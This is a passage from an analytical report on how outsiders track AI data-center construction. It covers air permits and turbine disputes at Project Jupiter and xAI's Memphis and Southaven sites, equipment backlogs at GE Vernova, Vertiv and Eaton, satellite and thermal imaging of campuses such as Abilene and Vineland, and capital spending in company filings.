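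In June Oracle told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027. Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029, mainly because of the pipeline. The air permit has since fallen further behind. The state had planned to decide by August 25, but the New Mexico Supreme Court paused the case for almost a month. New modeling that the state requested also doubled the estimated concentrations of pollutants, and Oracle's October changes then required another technical review. KRWG's *State, developers ask to delay public hearing on Project Jupiter* (2026) reports that on November 3 the department and the developers asked to cancel a hearing set for December 7. The department could not estimate how long its review would take. Governor-elect Deb Haaland has said she will pause large data-center projects on her first day in office.

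Oracle no longer looks able to meet its date for the whole campus. Even if the permit came in January, the company would have less than six months to install the fuel cells and connect them to a pipeline that has not been built. The records support a long delay, but they give weaker support for 2029, when SemiAnalysis forecasts the pipeline will be finished. The developers are also negotiating with the local utility, El Paso Electric, for backup power, and a large enough connection could let some buildings open sooner.

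### xAI's turbines in Memphis and Southaven

Project Jupiter has an extensive permit file but no power plant, while xAI (now SpaceXAI) ran turbines at two sites around Memphis before it had permits for them. At Colossus 1 in Memphis, the company ran as many as 35 gas turbines that the NAACP, a civil-rights organization, said had no permits. It later removed 20 and obtained permits for the remaining 15, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit*. An analyst working only from the final permit would have missed more than half of the turbines.

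The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents the NAACP, documented the Memphis turbines with thermal images. An ordinary aerial photograph can show how many turbines are on a site. A thermal image can also show how many are running, because running turbines are hot. However, it covers only the moment of the flight and does not measure how much electricity each turbine is producing.

xAI then built a second gas plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, to supply Colossus 2. In July 2025 the state's environmental agency told the company that it needed no air permits because the turbines, which sit on trailers, were "mobile" and "temporary". They can run for up to 12 months on that basis. The agency has since given some of them five more months because the permanent turbines, which do have permits, are late, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration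 request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

There is no permit to consult, so the best public count of the temporary turbines comes from a lawsuit. The NAACP sued in April 2026, alleging that the site had at least 27 turbines with a combined capacity of at least 495 MW, or about 18 MW each, according to the figures in The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*. The suit now concerns 69 turbines, which would total about 1.27 GW if the newer ones are the same average size. These figures are based on a plaintiff's claims, and some of the turbines may be spares.

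Judge Debra Brown has twice refused to dismiss the case. On October 19 she rejected the Justice Department's argument that the federal government could end the suit on its own authority. On October 30 she rejected xAI's argument that its turbines were exempt, ruling that they are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air-quality plan. She has not decided whether xAI broke the law, and the state maintains that the turbines comply with its rules. The NAACP's request for an order to stop the turbines was still pending at the time of the second ruling. On November 30 the federal government asked for permission to appeal (Setty, 2026, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*). If the October 30 ruling stands, operators in Mississippi will find it much harder to avoid a permit by leaving turbines on their trailers.

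### Where the records are public

Access to local filings varies greatly by place. UnGovr's *Data Center Data Sources* describes the records behind one public tracker. For Virginia, these include air permits, backup generator inventories and county land-use cases; for California, backup generator registrations and environmental reviews; and for Ireland, planning registers and industrial emissions licenses. Elsewhere, Epoch sometimes finds no permits online, which makes a site's future especially hard to judge if construction has not started.

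Even within one state, access can change during a case. In December 2025 the New Mexico Environmental Law Center complained that the state had released Project Jupiter's applications with large parts blacked out, according to Buffalo's Fire's *NM Environmental Law Center calls for greater access* (2025). El Chuqueño had to file a public-records request for its copies, which omitted the turbine models. By October 2026 the state had published thousands of pages, including the emails about the new pollution modeling. Much of that material became public because opponents were contesting the permit. A similar project without organized opposition could be approved with far less made public.

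## Orders and backlogs for electrical equipment

Project Jupiter's developers applied for air permits before they had secured their turbines. Many other developers reserve equipment first, sometimes before they have chosen a site. Manufacturers report these orders to investors every quarter. The reports include orders for projects that developers keep secret, but they rarely show where the equipment will go.

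### Why developers order early

A large data center needs transformers, diesel generators, chillers or cooling towers, and switchgear (the breakers and switches that distribute power and cut off faulty circuits). A site that makes its own electricity also needs gas turbines or fuel cells. The items that take longest to arrive determine when the developer has to start buying.

Suppose a developer wants to open a data center in January 2029 and needs six months to install and test a large transformer. The transformer must arrive by July 2028. With a lead time of three years, the middle of the usual range, the developer has to order it by July 2025. If the building takes 18 months, construction can start as late as July 2027, two years after the order.

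Knuhtsen and colleagues put lead times for most critical items at more than a year. They say that GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have sold the output of their main production lines three to four years ahead. A single part can delay a whole transformer. Suppliers now quote three to five years for the bushings (insulated fittings) used in the tap changers that the German company Reinhausen makes to adjust a transformer's voltage. These waits are much longer than JLL's average of 33 weeks, presumably because that average includes many ordinary items. SemiAnalysis, which sells a model of this supply chain, does not name the companies behind its quotes, so outsiders can't check them.

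GE Vernova, which makes turbines and grid equipment, says it was taking reservations in July for gas turbines to be delivered in 2031, according to Martucci (2026), in *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*. It has since begun selling delivery slots for 2032.

New factories will take years to shorten the queues. Hitachi Energy announced a plant in South Boston, Virginia, in September 2025 and expects to open it in 2028. GE Vernova plans to be able to make 30 GW of gas turbines a year by 2030.

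### How a backlog can grow while building does not

Orders are the contracts a manufacturer accepts during a period. Its backlog is the value of the orders it has accepted and not yet delivered, so in the simplest case:

backlog at the end = backlog at the start + orders − deliveries − cancellations

The book-to-bill ratio is orders divided by deliveries, and companies usually measure deliveries by sales. A ratio above 1 means the backlog is growing. A slot reservation is a weaker commitment than a firm order. The buyer pays to hold a place in a factory's future schedule before placing the order.

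None of these figures is a count of buildings. In the table, a hypothetical manufacturer delivers 100 transformers a year and starts the year with 100 on order at $1 million each. In every row, it delivers those 100 for $100 million, and the number of data centers its customers build stays the same.

| What changes during the year | New orders | Backlog at the end | Book-to-bill |
|---|---|---|---|
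| Nothing | 100 × $1.0M = $100M | $100M | 1.0 |
| Prices rise by 20% | 100 × $1.2M = $120M | $120M | 1.2 |
| Customers order 18 months ahead instead of 12 | 150 × $1.0M = $150M | $150M | 1.5 |
| Customers add 20 orders that duplicate ones at a rival | 120 × $1.0M = $120M | $120M | 1.2 |
| All three | 170 × $1.2M = $204M | $204M | 2.0 |

In the last row, the backlog doubles with no additional buildings. Ordering earlier raises new orders only temporarily. Once every customer orders 18 months ahead, new orders fall back to 100 a year and the book-to-bill ratio returns to 1, but the backlog stays at 150 transformers. The ratio can therefore fall simply because customers have stopped moving their orders earlier.

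Two of these changes are visible in the market. MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026) reports that GE Vernova's chief executive, Scott Strazik, said new gas contracts cost 10–20% more than at the end of 2025, on a comparable basis. Buyers are also ordering further ahead. Duplicate orders are much harder to detect because each manufacturer sees only its own customers.

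### Results for the third quarter of 2026

GE Vernova's orders rose 96% from a year earlier, excluding acquisitions and currency changes, to $29.3 billion, according to Zonebourse's *GE Vernova : réaction glaciale de Wall Street malgré de solides résultats* (2026). Revenue was $12.6 billion, for a book-to-bill ratio of 2.3. The backlog grew by $20 billion in three months to $197 billion. Orders exceeded revenue by only about $17 billion, so some of the increase must have come from adjustments, such as changes in the estimated value of existing contracts.

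Vertiv (2026), which makes power and cooling equipment, reported that its organic orders (those excluding acquisitions and currency effects) had more than doubled from a year earlier. Sales rose 61% to $4.3 billion. The earnings release and its attachments omitted both the backlog and the book-to-bill ratio, according to 张's article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, *AI液冷龙头Vertiv Q3营收同比增长61%，订单增速超100%，盘前暴涨超15%*. The previous year's figures allow a rough estimate of the ratio. For the third quarter of 2025, Vertiv (2025) reported a ratio of about 1.4 and a backlog of $9.5 billion. Sales that quarter were about $2.7 billion, so orders were about $3.7 billion. More than double that would be at least about $7.5 billion, or 1.7 times the latest quarter's sales.

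Eaton makes switchgear, transformers and other equipment for distributing power. Eaton (2026) reported that the backlog in its electrical businesses had grown 46% in a year and that their book-to-bill ratio over the past twelve months was 1.2. The backlog rose 33% in its Electrical Americas segment and 121% in Electrical Global. The 121% figure probably overstates the growth in demand, because Eaton bought Boyd Thermal, a maker of cooling equipment, early in 2026, and Boyd's existing orders presumably joined the backlog. The purchase accounted for 31 of the 58 percentage points of growth in Electrical Global's sales. The segment's organic orders, which exclude the purchase, rose 51% on a twelve-month average.

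| | Orders | Backlog | Book-to-bill | Other customers and business included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GE Vernova | $29.3B, up 96% | $197B | 2.3, calculated | Power companies, grids, service contracts |
| Vertiv | Up more than 100% | Not in the release | At least 1.7, estimated | Telecom networks, commercial and industrial sites |
| Eaton, electrical | Up 39% (Americas) and 51% (Global), twelve-month average | Up 46% | 1.2, over twelve months | Utilities, factories, homes |

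These figures can't be added up or ranked because they cover different periods, and GE Vernova's backlog includes years of maintenance work on machines that customers already own.

### The gigawatts in GE Vernova's order book

GE Vernova also measures its gas turbines under contract in gigawatts, which removes the effect of prices. Its annual results show that the total rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. The later split of this total into firm orders and reservations comes from the company's earnings calls, and MarketBeat (2026) published a transcript of the first.

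| End of | Firm backlog | Slot reservations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 40 GW | 43 GW | 83 GW |
| March 2026 | 44 GW | 56 GW | 100 GW |
| June 2026 | 53 GW | 63 GW | 116 GW |

Press reports often confuse firm backlog with slot reservations. The headline of Martucci's article calls all 116 GW "backlog", which is more than twice the firm figure. Particle.news' *GE Vernova Posts Strong Quarter as AI Demand Locks Up Turbine Capacity* wrongly describes the entire March total of 100 GW as slot reservations.

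In the second quarter, GE Vernova (2026) signed 20 GW of orders and reservations and shipped 3 GW. Its firm backlog grew by 9 GW after those shipments, so additions to it must have totaled about 12 GW. The book-to-bill ratio in gigawatts was about 4 for firm orders, or almost 7 with reservations included. At that shipping rate, the firm backlog would last more than four years.

The total reached 122 GW by the end of September, up only 6 GW, the smallest increase in a year. Yet the value of the company's orders that quarter nearly doubled from a year earlier. One likely reason is that customers turned reservations into firm orders, which adds to the dollar backlog but leaves the total in gigawatts unchanged. Higher prices would also raise the value of orders without adding gigawatts.

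### Whether a backlog predicts construction

To predict data-center construction from a backlog, an analyst has to assume that the orders are firm and are for data centers, that the sites are known, and that the equipment will arrive on time. The evidence for each assumption varies by manufacturer.

Many orders are backed by substantial advance payments. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that buyers of behind-the-meter systems now routinely prepay 10–15% to secure a place in the queue. Vertiv's deferred revenue, which is money from customers for work it has yet to do, grew by about $2.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to 张, or over a fifth of its sales in that period. SoftBank, a Japanese technology investor, has paid GE Vernova more than half the price of just under 8 GW of equipment for a project in Ohio. Slot reservations are less binding than orders, and they made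 up 54% of the gigawatts that GE Vernova's customers had ordered or reserved as of June.

The second assumption, that the equipment is for data centers, is much weaker. GE Vernova's gas customers in the second quarter included buyers in Brazil and Qatar, and more than half the gigawatts under contract were for its largest turbines, which the company expects to run almost constantly. Such turbines usually go into power stations, which may supply data centers but also supply other customers. A utility's order does not show how much of the electricity will go to data centers.

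The only available figure for GE Vernova's data-center orders is about $2.4 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which would be 13% of the quarter's $18.3 billion in orders. It comes from the same Particle.news summary that misdescribed the reservations, so it needs confirmation. It appears to cover substations, transformers and similar equipment from the Electrification division, and would exclude turbines that power data centers.

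Electrification orders fell 9% in the third quarter while the company's total orders rose 96%, according to finanzen.at's *GE Vernova's Orders Jumped 96%* (2026). An investor who treated the total as a sign of data-center demand would have missed the decline in the division that sells to data centers most directly. Large grid contracts make the division's orders uneven, however, and Strazik expects the fourth quarter to be its strongest of the year, partly because of a $1.5 billion order for a power-transmission project in India.

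Eaton has no data-center segment and attributes its record orders to strength across its markets. Vertiv depends far more on data centers, so its orders are the best guide of the three, although its release does not separate data-center orders from the rest. All three order books exclude equipment from Chinese manufacturers, which Knuhtsen and colleagues say are quietly supplying some US projects. They believe xAI probably uses transformers or circuit breakers from one of these manufacturers, Sieyuan.

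Manufacturers seldom disclose which site an order is for. SoftBank's order is unusual because Strazik has said it is for a single location. Hyperscalers now order transformers and switchgear while they are still defining a project, and they hold land in several places. If one site loses its permit, the company can often send standard equipment to another. An order may therefore be good evidence that a company will build somewhere but poor evidence about any particular campus.

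How soon orders become shipments depends on the product. Vertiv sold about $10.2 billion of goods and services in the first nine months of 2026, more than its entire backlog in September 2025, so its latest orders mainly indicate its 2027 sales. GE Vernova does not expect shipments for the SoftBank project to increase much until 2028 and 2029.

DataOne, the developer of Nebius's New Jersey campus, planned to deliver the first 50 MW in four months, but Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the phase took 10 or 11. Late equipment from a few suppliers added two months, and fitting the electrical and cooling systems then took far longer than building the shell. Customers' delays can also postpone a manufacturer's sales. Vertiv partly blamed the timing of projects when its second-quarter sales fell slightly short of forecasts.

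### Would cancellations empty the backlogs?

Developers who abandon data-center projects may also cancel their orders for transformers and cooling systems, and investors have worried about this. Shares in AI infrastructure companies fell in the months before October 2026 amid concerns about financing and delayed data centers, according to IBTimes Australia's *Vertiv Stock Surges 13% as AI Data Center Boom Doubles Orders* (2026). Reports such as TechSpot's (2026), which repeated the estimate that up to half of the US capacity due in 2026 would be late or canceled, made the risk seem immediate.

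Knuhtsen and colleagues reply that most canceled projects had never ordered equipment, because developers usually drop them at the planning stage. Projects in the order books have generally prepaid, and many have broken ground. If one of them fails, the manufacturer can sell its place to the next buyer in a queue three to four years long.

Project Jupiter fits the first part of this argument, because its developers had not settled on their turbines and so may have had no orders to cancel when Oracle switched to fuel cells. SemiAnalysis bases the wider claim on its own private records of suppliers and projects. Vertiv's orders more than doubled in the quarter after the article appeared, which is consistent with the claim, but new orders on that scale could also hide some cancellations.

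The argument about freed places depends on the queue staying long. Suppose a factory that makes 100 turbines a year has 400 on order, and customers cancel 40. The factory still has more than three and a half years of work, and it may resell the 40 places at a higher price. But if AI companies cut spending at the same time, many of the buyers further back would want to leave too, and those with only a reservation would lose the least by doing so. Strazik himself has cautioned that the industry has never been through a market like this one.

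The reply is a reason to rely less on the backlog for tracking construction. If canceled projects had ordered nothing, and the rare canceled order passes to another buyer, the backlog will hardly change when developers abandon data centers. The new buyer might be a power company in another country. Sales are a better guide to current building because manufacturers generally record them on delivery. Vertiv's organic sales grew 55% in the third quarter and those of Eaton's Electrical Americas segment grew 22%, though both figures include price increases and some equipment for other kinds of building.

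## Satellite and aerial images of building sites

Manufacturers' sales indicate how much equipment leaves the factories, but not where it goes. Photographs from satellites, planes and drones can show whether a particular site has a roof, a substation and cooling equipment on a given date, whatever its owner has announced. Analysts also use the photographs to estimate a building's power capacity, mainly by counting its cooling units.

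### Finding a site

Analysts usually find data centers by following a lead, most often from a news report, a company announcement or a permit. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained image analyst, warns that even very large data centers can look too generic to recognize without one. For example, Epoch AI learned from the New York Times that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi. Its researchers looked over the county on Google Earth, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center they already knew in Indiana. They also find sites by accident, as when they came across Amazon and Microsoft sites while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio.

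Software may eventually do more of the searching. Knuhtsen and colleagues say SemiAnalysis has trained a model on hundreds of thousands of satellite images, but do not give its error rate. The Federation considers automated detection still mostly conceptual, because data centers are hard to distinguish from other industrial buildings.

The features below are typical, but they vary by company and country.

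| Feature | How it looks from above | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Largest building on the site, with a flat, pale roof | Warehouses look similar but have trucks and loading bays around them |
| Cooling towers | Rectangular blocks with a few large fans | Some air-cooled equipment also has large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | Rows of boxes with many small fans | In blurred images the fans disappear |
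| Backup generators | Rows of narrow boxes without fans, close to the hall | The rows can look like chillers |
| Gas turbines | Larger units with round exhaust stacks | The power plant may be miles away |
| Substation | Gray slab with transformers and steel frames | It may serve a neighbor, or stand indoors, as some do in China and the United Arab Emirates |

Epoch relies on the combination of cooling equipment, generators and a substation. A large building with all three is unlikely to be a warehouse.

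### Free, paid and thermal images

The resolution of an image is the length of ground that each pixel covers. The European Sentinel-2 satellites provide free and frequent images at 10 meters per pixel. The Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates covers 100,000 square meters, or about 1,000 of those pixels, which is enough to show when workers cleared the land and put on the roof. A cooling fan 5.5 meters across would fill only about half the width of one pixel.

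At 30 centimeters per pixel, the same fan is about 18 pixels wide. Analysts can identify most of the features in the table at 50 centimeters, but they need 30 centimeters or better to count the small fans on a chiller. Companies such as Airbus and Vantor sell these images for roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a recent image of one site can cost several thousand dollars. Google Earth has sharp images for free, but users can't choose the date. Paying customers can have a satellite photograph a site on a particular day, unless clouds block the view.

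Most analysts use free images to follow construction and buy a few high-resolution ones to count equipment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026) lists only five high-resolution images for a campus under construction since mid-2024.

None of these images show whether the computers are running. Drones with thermal cameras can help, because nearly all the electricity computers use turns into heat, which the cooling equipment has to release outdoors. In late 2025 SynMax flew a drone over the first two buildings at Abilene and found their heat exchangers warm throughout, according to its *Vulcan Weekly Research*. The company, which sells these flights, treats warm exchangers as proof of active computing and cold ones as a sign that a building is idle or offline.

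Thermal images don't reliably show whether a data center is in use. SynMax expects some heat while builders test the equipment, before any customer is using it. At Microsoft's Fairwater campus in Wisconsin, a flight in August 2026 found no strong heat signal from one of two finished halls, although Microsoft had declared the facility operational. SynMax's *Thermal Confirms Load at Microsoft's Fairwater MKE04* (2026) attributes this to cooling units on the side of the hall, which a camera looking down can't measure. The flight also took place around midday, when sunshine warms roofs and idle equipment, so running equipment stands out less.

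Thermal satellites could eventually check more sites than drones can. HotSat-2, which the company SatVu launched in March 2026, has a resolution of 3.5 meters.

### Dating construction

A series of images is often enough to test a company's schedule. In October 2024 Khazna, the developer of the Ajman data center, said that it had broken ground. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before showed the outline of the site and disturbed soil, so the claim was accurate. In April 2025 Khazna announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed unfinished foundations. The Federation's analyst judged that the steel was only nearing completion in August, but allowed that Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had first promised to open in the third quarter of 2025, but by April its date for the initial phase was December 2026.

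Missing cooling equipment can also be evidence of delay. Core Scientific had promised to deliver 250 MW to CoreWeave by the end of 2025, much of it at its campus in Denton, Texas. An image from October 29 showed several Denton buildings without chillers. Knuhtsen and colleagues concluded that the company would miss the date, and they say they warned their clients before CoreWeave reported its results.

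A building that looks finished may still be months from opening. At Abilene, Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but fewer cars were parked beside them than beside the two buildings already in use. In April Oracle said 200 MW was operational, which matched the capacity of only the first two buildings. Epoch therefore estimated that Buildings 3 and 4 opened on May 23, allowing a month after Oracle's statement.

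Epoch also estimates opening dates by comparing buildings. In March, Building 8 at Abilene looked about as advanced as Building 3 had in September 2025. Epoch assumed that Building 3 opened seven months later, in April, so it expected Building 8 to open in early November. But Epoch's timeline now has Building 3 opening in late May, and the same reasoning would put Building 8 in late November. The last two buildings account for 206 MW of the 824 MW of IT power that Epoch lists for the campus. Oracle had confirmed the delivery of the other 618 MW in September.

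Cleared land is weaker evidence of a site's final size. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) projects 395 MW of IT power for Google's campus in Omaha, Nebraska, by 2028, but 158 MW of this is for two buildings that Epoch expects only because Google has cleared enough land for them. At Fairwater, Microsoft changed the design after workers had graded land for one set of buildings, and by May 2026 they were grading it again for another.

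### From cooling equipment to megawatts

Epoch starts its power estimates with the cooling equipment. It collected manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products and found that visible features predict how much heat a unit can remove. For an air-cooled chiller, the number of fans is a good guide. Epoch uses a separate model for cooling towers, because evaporating water carries away far more heat than blowing air over dry coils. Together, the models use the number of fans, their diameter and the unit's floor space.

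It then applies two formulas:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from sources other than the computers, such as power supplies and lighting. The total cooling capacity therefore lies between IT power and facility power, so the overhead should be more than 1 and less than the peak PUE.

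One of Google's buildings in Omaha has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Epoch's model gives them a combined capacity of 210.5 MW. The last two rows of the table use Epoch's default peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1.

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity per tower | From the fans and size of the tower | 30.1 MW |
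| Total cooling capacity | 7 × 30.1 MW | 210.5 MW |
| IT power | 210.5 MW ÷ 1.1 | 191 MW |
| Facility power | 191 MW × 1.2 | 230 MW |

A permit for the site can be used to check the second row. It lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. The industry's standard conversion is three gallons per minute per cooling-tower ton, which is 4,396 watts of heat. The towers can therefore handle 48,160 tons, or about 212 MW, less than 1% above the model's result.

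The match confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but not how much the computers produce. Applying the formula to the towers alone, with an overhead between 1 and 1.2, gives the building an IT power of 175 to 211 MW, more than double the 79 MW that Epoch lists. For this site, Epoch also used regulatory filings and information about Google's chips, and presumably gave them more weight. Google may have installed more towers than it needs, or may not plan to fill the building.

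Epoch can estimate a building's power from its chip count instead of its cooling. It considers this method more reliable, though chip counts are harder to get. Each building at Abilene is designed for about 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Nvidia rates the GPU at about 1.2 kW, and Epoch multiplies GPU power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the IT equipment. This gives 104 MW per building, close to the 103 MW that Crusoe reported. If the 50,000 were two-GPU superchips, the estimate would be 209 MW, so they are almost certainly individual GPUs.

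### How large the errors are

Epoch has found a true cooling capacity for only two sites, and its model was nearly exact for both. For other sites, it compared the model's estimates with reference values, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. The model's estimates ranged from 77% to 118% of the reference values, which are often estimates themselves. Epoch also adjusted the model after seeing the reference data, to reduce its largest errors, so the model may do worse on new sites.

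Further analysis by Epoch suggests that an estimate of IT power will be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, that means a range of 71 to 140 MW. According to manufacturers' specifications, actual cooling capacity could be half or twice the model's estimate, depending on how an operator runs the equipment, though Epoch has not seen an error that large in practice. TechSpot attributes this uncertainty to fan speed, which satellite images do not show.

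The Federation gives Epoch's estimates for xAI's Colossus 1 as roughly 200 to 500 MW and calls them consistent with the published 300 MW, but a range that wide would be consistent with almost any plausible figure. The Federation's analyst got a narrower estimate from the site's substations. One was about the same size as another that the local utility had rated at 150 MW, so the analyst inferred the same capacity. The utility's announcement of an additional 150 MW for the site supported this.

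Epoch's six estimates of facility power at Abilene range from 139 to 190 MW per building, or 1.1 to 1.5 GW for all eight buildings. Its preferred estimate of 147 MW gives a total of 1.18 GW and, with 103 MW of IT power per building, implies a peak PUE of about 1.43. In September 2026 Oracle said the six buildings it had delivered represented 618 MW, or exactly 103 MW each. This is good evidence for the IT figure, but it does not test the cooling model, because the 103 MW came from Crusoe, not from that model.

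All these error ranges assume that the analyst has identified the equipment correctly. When Epoch applied its cooling-tower model to the Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, because the machines were actually air-cooled condensers. They are easy to mistake for cooling towers because their fans are so large. Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure* describes 172 fans, each 20 feet (6.1 meters) across, and these are larger than the fans on Omaha's cooling towers.

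Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* (2026) now gives the first building 369 MW of IT power, a quarter of the mistaken result. If all 172 fans serve that building, each supports about 2 MW of computers, whereas each Omaha fan provides 15 MW of cooling in the tower model. Epoch AI's earlier *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* (November 2025) projected around a gigawatt for each building, but called these estimates more speculative than its others. At a peak PUE of 1.2 to 1.4, the current estimate for the first building corresponds to 443 to 517 MW of total power.

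### Nebius's New Jersey campus

At Vineland, New Jersey, the developer DataOne is building a campus of up to 300 MW for Nebius, which installs and manages the servers and sells the computing power to Microsoft. "Delivery" can therefore mean either DataOne handing a building to Nebius or Nebius providing a service to Microsoft.

The table sets the companies' statements beside the images. It draws on Knuhtsen and colleagues' account, Cleanview's *Nebius Vineland*, and SynMax's drone flights.

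| Date | What the companies said | What images showed |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 25 MW by July, 50 MW by September, 100 MW by the end of the year | |
| September 2025 | The first 50 MW building is about to be delivered | Chillers for only 25 MW going onto the roof |
| November 2025 | Nebius has delivered the first part of Microsoft's order | |
| December 15, 2025 | | Second set of chillers still going in |
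| January 2026 | | 32 cooling units on the roof |
| February 2026 | Nebius has delivered the second part | |
| March 9, 2026 | All deliveries to Microsoft are on time | First building finished but cold, second at the steel-frame stage |
| June 3, 2026 | | No heat from either building |
| June 25, 2026 | | About 25 of 62 generators running, parts of the first roof warm |

The images leave little doubt that DataOne missed its original targets. Nebius could still be on time, as it claims, because it signed its contract with Microsoft in September 2025, after those targets had started to slip, and the contract has its own dates.

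Analysts disagree about when the first building opened. Knuhtsen and colleagues estimate that the full 50 MW was ready in January or February 2026, when the chillers were in place. Epoch AI's *Microsoft-Nebius New Jersey* (2026) also has the building operating from early 2026, with 50 MW of IT power and 70 MW for the whole facility. Epoch relies on an April 15 image showing about 30 chillers, but it takes the date from Knuhtsen and colleagues' SemiAnalysis estimate, so the two dates are not independent. A July image showed more chillers on the ground, but Epoch left its figure unchanged because they did not appear to be connected.

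SynMax found no heat on its first flight (*From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, 2026) or its second (*Still Cold*). It found clear signs of operation only on the June 25 flight (SynMax, 2026). The limited power supply makes it more plausible that the building was cold in March. Cleanview reports that the grid provides only about 5 MW and that the gas engines DataOne had ordered were not visible in the January images. Without a large temporary supply, the building could not have run anywhere near 50 MW. Residents recorded a persistent hum in March, which may have come from generators or construction work.

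In August the investigative outlet Floodlight reported at least 45 generators running without permits, and New Jersey regulators fined the site $1.1 million, according to UA.News' *Nebius plans to spend $40 billion on AI infrastructure in 2027*, which summarizes a TechCrunch report. In November Nebius acknowledged that it would deliver only slightly more than half of Microsoft's capacity by the end of 2026 and the rest in the second quarter of 2027.

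The chillers at Vineland show the earliest date the building could have run at full load. Finding when it actually started requires evidence of power or heat, and SynMax's three flights were weeks or months apart.

### What images miss

Amazon's standard data centers can each hold tens of thousands of its Trainium AI chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside, and Epoch's cooling model does not cover them. This is a significant gap because Amazon owns the largest site on Epoch's list. For now, estimates for these buildings have to come from other evidence, such as permits or chip numbers, though Epoch expects the design to become less practical as chips produce more heat.

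Satellites can't see into a finished building. Images taken before the roof goes on sometimes show the floor layout for racks, but not which chips the racks will hold or who will use them. Companies can also put data centers inside existing buildings, such as the converted warehouse that houses Colossus 1. Sites below 100 MW are harder to spot and get less news coverage, but Epoch says that together they add up to a significant amount of computing.

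Epoch estimates its coverage by comparing the computing power at the sites it lists with the total in its database of AI chip sales. As of December 3, 2026, it estimated that its list covered 46% of the world's deployed AI computing, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%.

Scaling up the 15.1 GW of IT power at Epoch's 96 sites in the same way gives a world total of 19 to 50 GW. The true range may be higher, because Epoch mostly leaves out sites that opened before 2024, whose older chips need more power for the same computing.

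Epoch AI's database has grown quickly since it launched in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States, which Epoch estimated accounted for about 15% of the world's AI computing. Much of that growth comes from adding sites that already existed or were already under construction, so using the database to measure the pace of building requires following the same sites over time.

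## Capital spending and construction in progress in company accounts

A company's accounts cover all its sites, including those no satellite analyst has found, but they report spending in dollars and rarely give addresses. Companies listed in the United States file a quarterly report, the 10-Q, and a longer annual report, the 10-K, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Microsoft's 10-K covers a year ending in June, while those of Amazon, Alphabet and Meta cover the calendar year.

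### Where to look in a filing

| Part of the filing | Line | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Cash-flow statement, investing activities | Purchases of property and equipment | Cash paid in the period for buildings, servers and other lasting assets |
| Cash-flow statement, financing activities | Principal payments on finance leases | Repayments on leased assets that the company treats as if it had bought them on credit |
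| Cash-flow statement, operating activities | Depreciation | The share of past spending charged against this period's profit |
| Cash-flow statement, supplementary lines | Property and equipment in accounts payable | Assets received but not yet paid for |
| Property note | Construction in progress | Spending to date on assets that are not yet in use |

The cash-flow statement is easy to find, and Amazon (2026) puts it before the other financial statements. The property note is further back, and some companies print it in full only once a year. Alphabet labels its construction in progress "assets not yet in service".

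### One building in the accounts

Suppose a company builds a data center with 100 MW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that 1 GW of IT power costs $38 billion, made up of $26 billion for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. At a tenth of that size, the servers and networking would cost $2.6 billion and the rest $1.2 billion. The company spends two years on construction, then installs the servers and networking and opens the site at the end of the third year.

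| Year | Capex | Construction in progress at year-end | Assets in use, at cost | Depreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.6B | $0.6B | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | $0.6B | $1.2B | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | $2.6B | 0 | $3.8B | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | $3.8B | $0.47B |

Depreciation starts only when the site opens. The last row spreads the cost of the computers over six years and that of the building over 30, ignoring land, which does not depreciate. Alphabet generally uses six years for servers and network equipment and seven to 40 for data centers (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Follow the CAPEX*). Over 90% of the depreciation in this example comes from the computers, so a jump in a company's depreciation is a good sign that it has started using new chips. A jump in capex is not, because a third of the money was spent before the site had any servers.

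### Why one company has several capex figures

News outlets published three figures for Amazon's capital spending from July to September 2026. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, gives $75.8 billion. Asianet Newsable's *Big Tech Capex Scorecard* gives $77.3 billion, and Fitzgerald gives $78.7 billion.

The differences are probably a matter of definition. When Amazon (2026) calculates its free cash flow, it reduces its capital spending by what it receives from property sales and incentives, which would give the lowest figure. Without that reduction, the figure is the middle one, and Fitzgerald adds finance leases. The choice of definition also affects industry totals. The Financial Times reports that the four largest companies spent $207 billion in the quarter, while Fitzgerald reports over $210 billion, and Amazon accounts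 for nearly all of the gap.

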